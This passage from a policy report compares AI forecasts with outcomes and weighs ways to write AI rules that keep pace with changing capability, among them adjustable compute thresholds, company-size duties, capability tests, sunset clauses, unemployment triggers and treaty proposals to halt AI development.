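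Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 Todd expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They passed 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. That total depends partly on whether developers count sales through cloud companies in full.

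Shorter-range forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. All three forecasts were too low, but their errors were small compared with Todd's.

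The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), at first overestimated the pace of progress. It described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, which the group then considered the most likely year, though its median estimates were later. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it estimated that measured progress was roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. By November 2026, the group's forecasts looked too slow. Even under its most aggressive model, the speedup the group inferred from METR's work at Anthropic had less than a 4% chance of occurring.

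Hardware doesn't explain these forecasting errors. Stewart reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Computing power has grown only slightly faster than the 2.3-fold a year that *AI in 2030* projected. Forecasts of electric power were wrong, but mainly because they underestimated how much AI data centres already had. EPRI's figure for 2025 was only a third of Epoch AI's later estimate.

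Todd's error came more from software than from hardware. Todd correctly predicted that larger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep working, but misjudged how much capability they would add. In the worked example, too, doubtful assumptions about software changed the answer far more than doubtful ones about chips.

Adoption is harder to judge. Revenue beat expectations while most workers still used AI for few of their tasks, which suggests forecasters underestimated how much a minority of heavy users would pay. But revenue also depends on price and on what the models can do, so we can't tell from revenue alone which part of a forecast was wrong.

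Forecasters were also far too confident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the result. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. A forecast of AI's working hours in 2028 needs a range at least as wide as the hundredfold one in the table.

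Todd scored forecasts over a period in which progress sped up, so cautious forecasters naturally did poorly. In a similar exercise after an 18-month plateau, the optimists would do poorly. Simply predicting faster progress in every forecast would be the wrong way to correct for the last error, since the AI Futures Project has erred first in one direction and then in the other.

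## How can policy be written for capability that keeps changing?

Every rule has to keep something fixed, or nobody can tell whether they are obeying it. Lawmakers who expect AI to keep improving can tie a rule to something steadier than today's capability, such as the size of a company or the seriousness of a harm. They can also appoint someone to update the rule.

| Design | What stays fixed | Who updates it | How fast | How it tends to fail |
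|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable compute threshold | The measure, but not the number | A regulator | Months, once it decides to act | The regulator waits, or can move the number only one way |
| Company size | A sum of money | Legislature or regulator | Every few years | Smaller developers catch up |
| Measured capability | The description of a dangerous ability | Whoever designs the tests | As fast as new tests appear | Tests saturate or miss the ability |
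| Expiry date | The date | Legislature | Every few years | A useful rule lapses |
| Unemployment or wages | An economic statistic | Nobody, since it works automatically | Weeks or months | Help arrives after the damage |
| Limits on training and research | AI capability itself | Governments, by treaty | Slowly | Someone evades the limits |
| Liability for harm | The kind of harm | Courts | Years per case | Some harms are too large to compensate |

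### Thresholds that a regulator can move

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article, as quoted in Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can make the change without reopening the whole Act, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament and member governments can block but don't have to pass.

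The EU has the legal power to change the threshold "when necessary", but no date by which it must decide. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission has much of the information it needs to decide. Its AI Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

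A July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The summary mentions only increases. Raising the thresholds would keep the law focused on the leading developers, but the official couldn't lower one as dangerous capabilities became cheaper.

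A July 2025 version of California's AI safety bill, SB 53, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to change the definitions, and leaves the decision to the legislature.

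SB 53 also requires developers to review and update their own safety frameworks every year, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A federal draft includes an annual review that closely tracks the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These reviews can be quick because no official has to approve a change. For the same reason, a company under pressure from competitors can use one to weaken its commitments, although it has to do so publicly.

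Even a diligent regulator's rules will lag behind AI capability. Suppose it reviews a threshold once a year, takes 180 days to write a new rule and gives companies 90 days to comply. If an important capability appears just after a review, a rule covering it takes full effect 635 days later. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI time horizons would grow about 29-fold in that period. Quarterly reviews would cut the delay to 361 days and the growth to about sevenfold. About half of the remaining delay would come from writing the rule.

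### Rules for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to companies. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

One advantage is that regulators no longer have to define training compute, a task that is getting harder. To define it, they would have to decide whether to count compute used to create synthetic training data, or compute from a run that failed and restarted. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a better design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers could reasonably decide either way on whether to cover the second model, and states might reach different answers.

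Rules for companies can also deal with dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing an algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems. Nobody has to decide what counts as a "new" model, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major capability it had discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a change in a firm's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs don't change in that way after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

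Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need far fewer updates, because leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. They are probably right about which companies lead, but not about budgets. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing was about 90 times its 2023 rate. If budgets keep growing at anything like that pace, a $1 billion threshold would soon stop distinguishing frontier companies from the rest.

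A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They worry more about dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to this. If the cost of reaching a capability falls threefold a year, a project that needs $1 billion today will need about $37 million in three years, and its developer could be far too small for the law to cover.

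Lawmakers can combine the two approaches. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. RAISE also uses a $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Duties triggered by what a model can do

A law could instead describe a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and require safeguards for any model that has it. Lawmakers then wouldn't have to guess how much computation or money the ability takes, but somebody would have to measure whether a model has it.

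The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Existing tests also become less useful as models improve. METR considers its time-horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a duty that starts at a 40-hour horizon would currently have no dependable test. If the law sets a pass mark on an easier test, nearly every new model will eventually pass, and the same duties will apply to weak and strong models.

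If the law names the ability and lets regulators choose the test, they can replace a test once it is saturated. But a new test can move the legal boundary even if the models haven't changed. For example, METR's measured doubling time shortened by about a fifth when it changed its tasks. Running the old and new tests on the same models for a while would at least show how far the boundary had moved.

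*The Closing Window* points out that researchers can't yet translate a benchmark score into a level of risk. This difficulty affects Anthropic's own safety policy, which sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up. METR's range for the company's speed-up includes values above and below that threshold, so it can't be used to determine whether the company has crossed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Outside testing reduces that incentive. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. FRONTIER and a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent organisations instead. Lawmakers could sensibly use company size to decide which companies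 to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards those companies need.

Some proposals base their rules on harm rather than capability. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Those thresholds won't go out of date as AI improves. To block a model before release, though, officials would have to predict how people will use it, and that prediction is harder to defend when the risk must be imminent.

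### Expiry dates and the 18-month start

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) recommends three tools for legislators who insist on writing AI laws. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays a rule until a condition is met, such as a regulator having the staff to enforce it. A review clause requires a later check on whether the rule worked, and should specify in advance who will check, by what measure, and which findings would lead to a change.

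The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft in Congress, has a sunset clause that would end its transparency and audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. On METR's trends, time horizons grow 48- to 330-fold in three years, so the first required review would come late. The default is also risky because the duties would lapse if Congress deadlocked, even if everyone agreed that AI had become more dangerous. A safer clause would require Congress to vote on a revised version and keep the old duties in force until it did.

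Sunrise clauses have the opposite weakness, because a government can postpone a law indefinitely by not funding the regulator. Dickinson and Frazier themselves doubt that legislators will use any of these tools well, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

The SAFE AI Act shows how much delay can remain in a law written to adapt. Its sponsor, Rep. Sara Jacobs, calls it "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

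Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, long enough for time horizons to grow 7- to 18-fold if METR's longer trends hold. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, so if it is right, the power to limit automated research would begin after such AI already existed. Only the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous models would begin almost immediately.

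Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would need evaluators and standards before it could judge a model. But Congress could stagger the dates when each duty takes effect. Companies can report incidents and admit inspectors within weeks, and those early reports and inspections would give CAISI the information it needs to write the harder rules.

### Help that starts when jobs or wages fall

Labour policy can avoid predicting AI capability. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Such a rule would work the same way whether AI, a banking crisis or a pandemic caused the rise.

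The national unemployment rate can miss the damage AI may do first, though. Suppose young workers in AI-exposed occupations, whose employment Brynjolfsson and colleagues found to be falling, make up 2% of the labour force. Even if 16% of them became unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about 0.3 points, too little to start the payments. Triggers for particular ages or occupations would be more sensitive, but they would also cause more false alarms because figures for small groups are noisier.

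Wage insurance responds to an individual worker's loss instead of a statistic. A past US scheme covered older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying up to half the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. To qualify, workers needed an official finding that trade had contributed to the job loss. A similar test for AI would be a mistake, since many hiring managers already admit to using AI as an excuse for layoffs. Covering the wage loss whatever its cause would cost more but avoid thousands of disputes over why employers cut jobs.

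All these triggers take effect after people have lost income. That delay is acceptable for cash support, which a government can send quickly if its payment system is ready. It is less acceptable for retraining, because a course takes months or years and AI may be able to do the new job by then.

### Proposals to hold capability still

Governments could also make the fixed-capability assumption true by law. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, describes a treaty that would do this. Governments would ban training above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes AI generally more capable or lets developers train across many small sites. People could keep using existing models, and inspectors would check each country's compliance.

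Better algorithms keep reducing the computation a dangerous model needs, so Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some limits on research. They might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This is conceivable while fairly few people can advance the frontier, but it would work far less well once AI systems could do the research.

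Barnett wants governments to prepare now because many of the changes that would make a treaty unworkable are permanent. The paper lists 15 such changes.

| Can governments undo it? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms, the creation or release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips scattered among many owners, society's dependence on AI |
| Possible | 4 | Company lobbying, a state's refusal to admit inspectors |

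A dangerous model would be especially hard to take back. Training one may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models fit in about a terabyte, and no known method lets one country prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends acting early on less demanding steps that would keep a treaty possible, such as chips that report their location, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and talks between the United States and China.

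Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks a treaty of this kind would fail. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and enriched uranium, whereas a data centre that trains AI looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Countries also tend to abandon agreements when compliance becomes expensive, as many did with climate targets, and AI offers military advantages as well as economic ones. Closed societies might cheat while open ones visibly complied. Restraint also means giving up better medical diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and patients would have reasons to oppose it.

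The argument about verification is weaker for today's largest training runs than Koonin allows. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a rented cluster, which is tiny by current standards. The largest AI sites draw about a gigawatt, and nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors would have plenty to examine. But the argument applies well to research and small training runs, and it gets stronger as algorithms improve. Koonin and Barnett largely agree on these facts but disagree about whether to attempt verification while inspection is still feasible.

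The objections about self-interest and lost benefits are harder to answer. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but each already had enough weapons to deter the other. Leaving existing models in use would preserve some benefits, but it would not help a patient who needs a drug that only a later model could find. Koonin would rather have companies document their models' abilities for a government body, governments strengthen defences, and countries agree only on narrow dangers, such as AI attacks on nuclear command systems.

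Slowing AI down is politically easier than stopping it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wants outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety. The exemption would remove a legal obstacle within the United States but wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

### The case against constant adjustment

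Companies plan large training runs well in advance, which is hard if the rules may change before a model is finished. Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as an early test of whether adaptable rules can also be predictable. A regulator could make such rules more predictable by changing thresholds on one fixed date a year and applying each change only to runs that start after it, but changes would then take longer to have an effect.

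Adjustable rules also give officials wide discretion. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit the "rate of growth in capabilities", but capability has no agreed unit. Whoever chose the measure would largely decide which companies had to slow down. Congress could narrow that discretion by requiring CAISI to publish its measure and reasons before applying a limit, and by letting companies appeal.

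Each revision also creates another opportunity for lobbying. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's October draft is weaker than FRONTIER and could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Revision can also substitute for decisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that this year's amendment of the AI Act left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems largely in place and mainly gave Brussels more time.

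Dickinson and Frazier would rely mostly on the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case. If an AI system publishes a damaging falsehood or causes a crash, a court can ask whether the developer designed it badly, whether its warnings were adequate and whether the user was careless. The court doesn't need to forecast what AI will be able to do. Lawsuits also uncover facts about failures, and judges are harder to lobby than regulators. Detailed statutes, by contrast, tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. California's old flammability rule for furniture became a national standard in practice and spread the use of potentially toxic flame retardants, whose risks people understood only later.

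Laws written in general language can still become outdated. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet Dickinson and Frazier acknowledge that courts have struggled to apply it to AI. A more serious limitation is that courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm. That works for a car crash, where a manufacturer or insurer can pay, but not for an engineered pandemic, which could kill more people than any company could compensate for. The case for rules before release is strongest for new systemic risks, where Dickinson and Frazier accept temporary, targeted laws.

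### What hardware gives notice of

Growth in computing is easier to anticipate than growth in capability, because data centres and chip factories take a long time to build. A regulator that collected construction plans, power contracts and chip orders could estimate, a year or more ahead, how large the biggest training runs might be and roughly how many AI agents companies could run. It could then hire inspectors or set next year's threshold before the new sites opened. An 18-month delay before a rule takes effect is tolerable if the rule applies to a data centre where construction has just begun.

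Better algorithms can arrive without such notice, because developers can use them on chips they already own. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, in September 2024. OpenAI's next frontier release, o1, improved mainly by learning to reason before it answered, rather than through the much larger training run many people had expected. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly would not have been covered by the bill.

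Algorithmic progress of 3- to 10-fold a year cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 5 to 32 over 18 months, without any new data centers or chips. Regulators can therefore schedule rules that depend on the amount of hardware, but for dangerous abilities they need frequent tests and an emergency power that is already in force.
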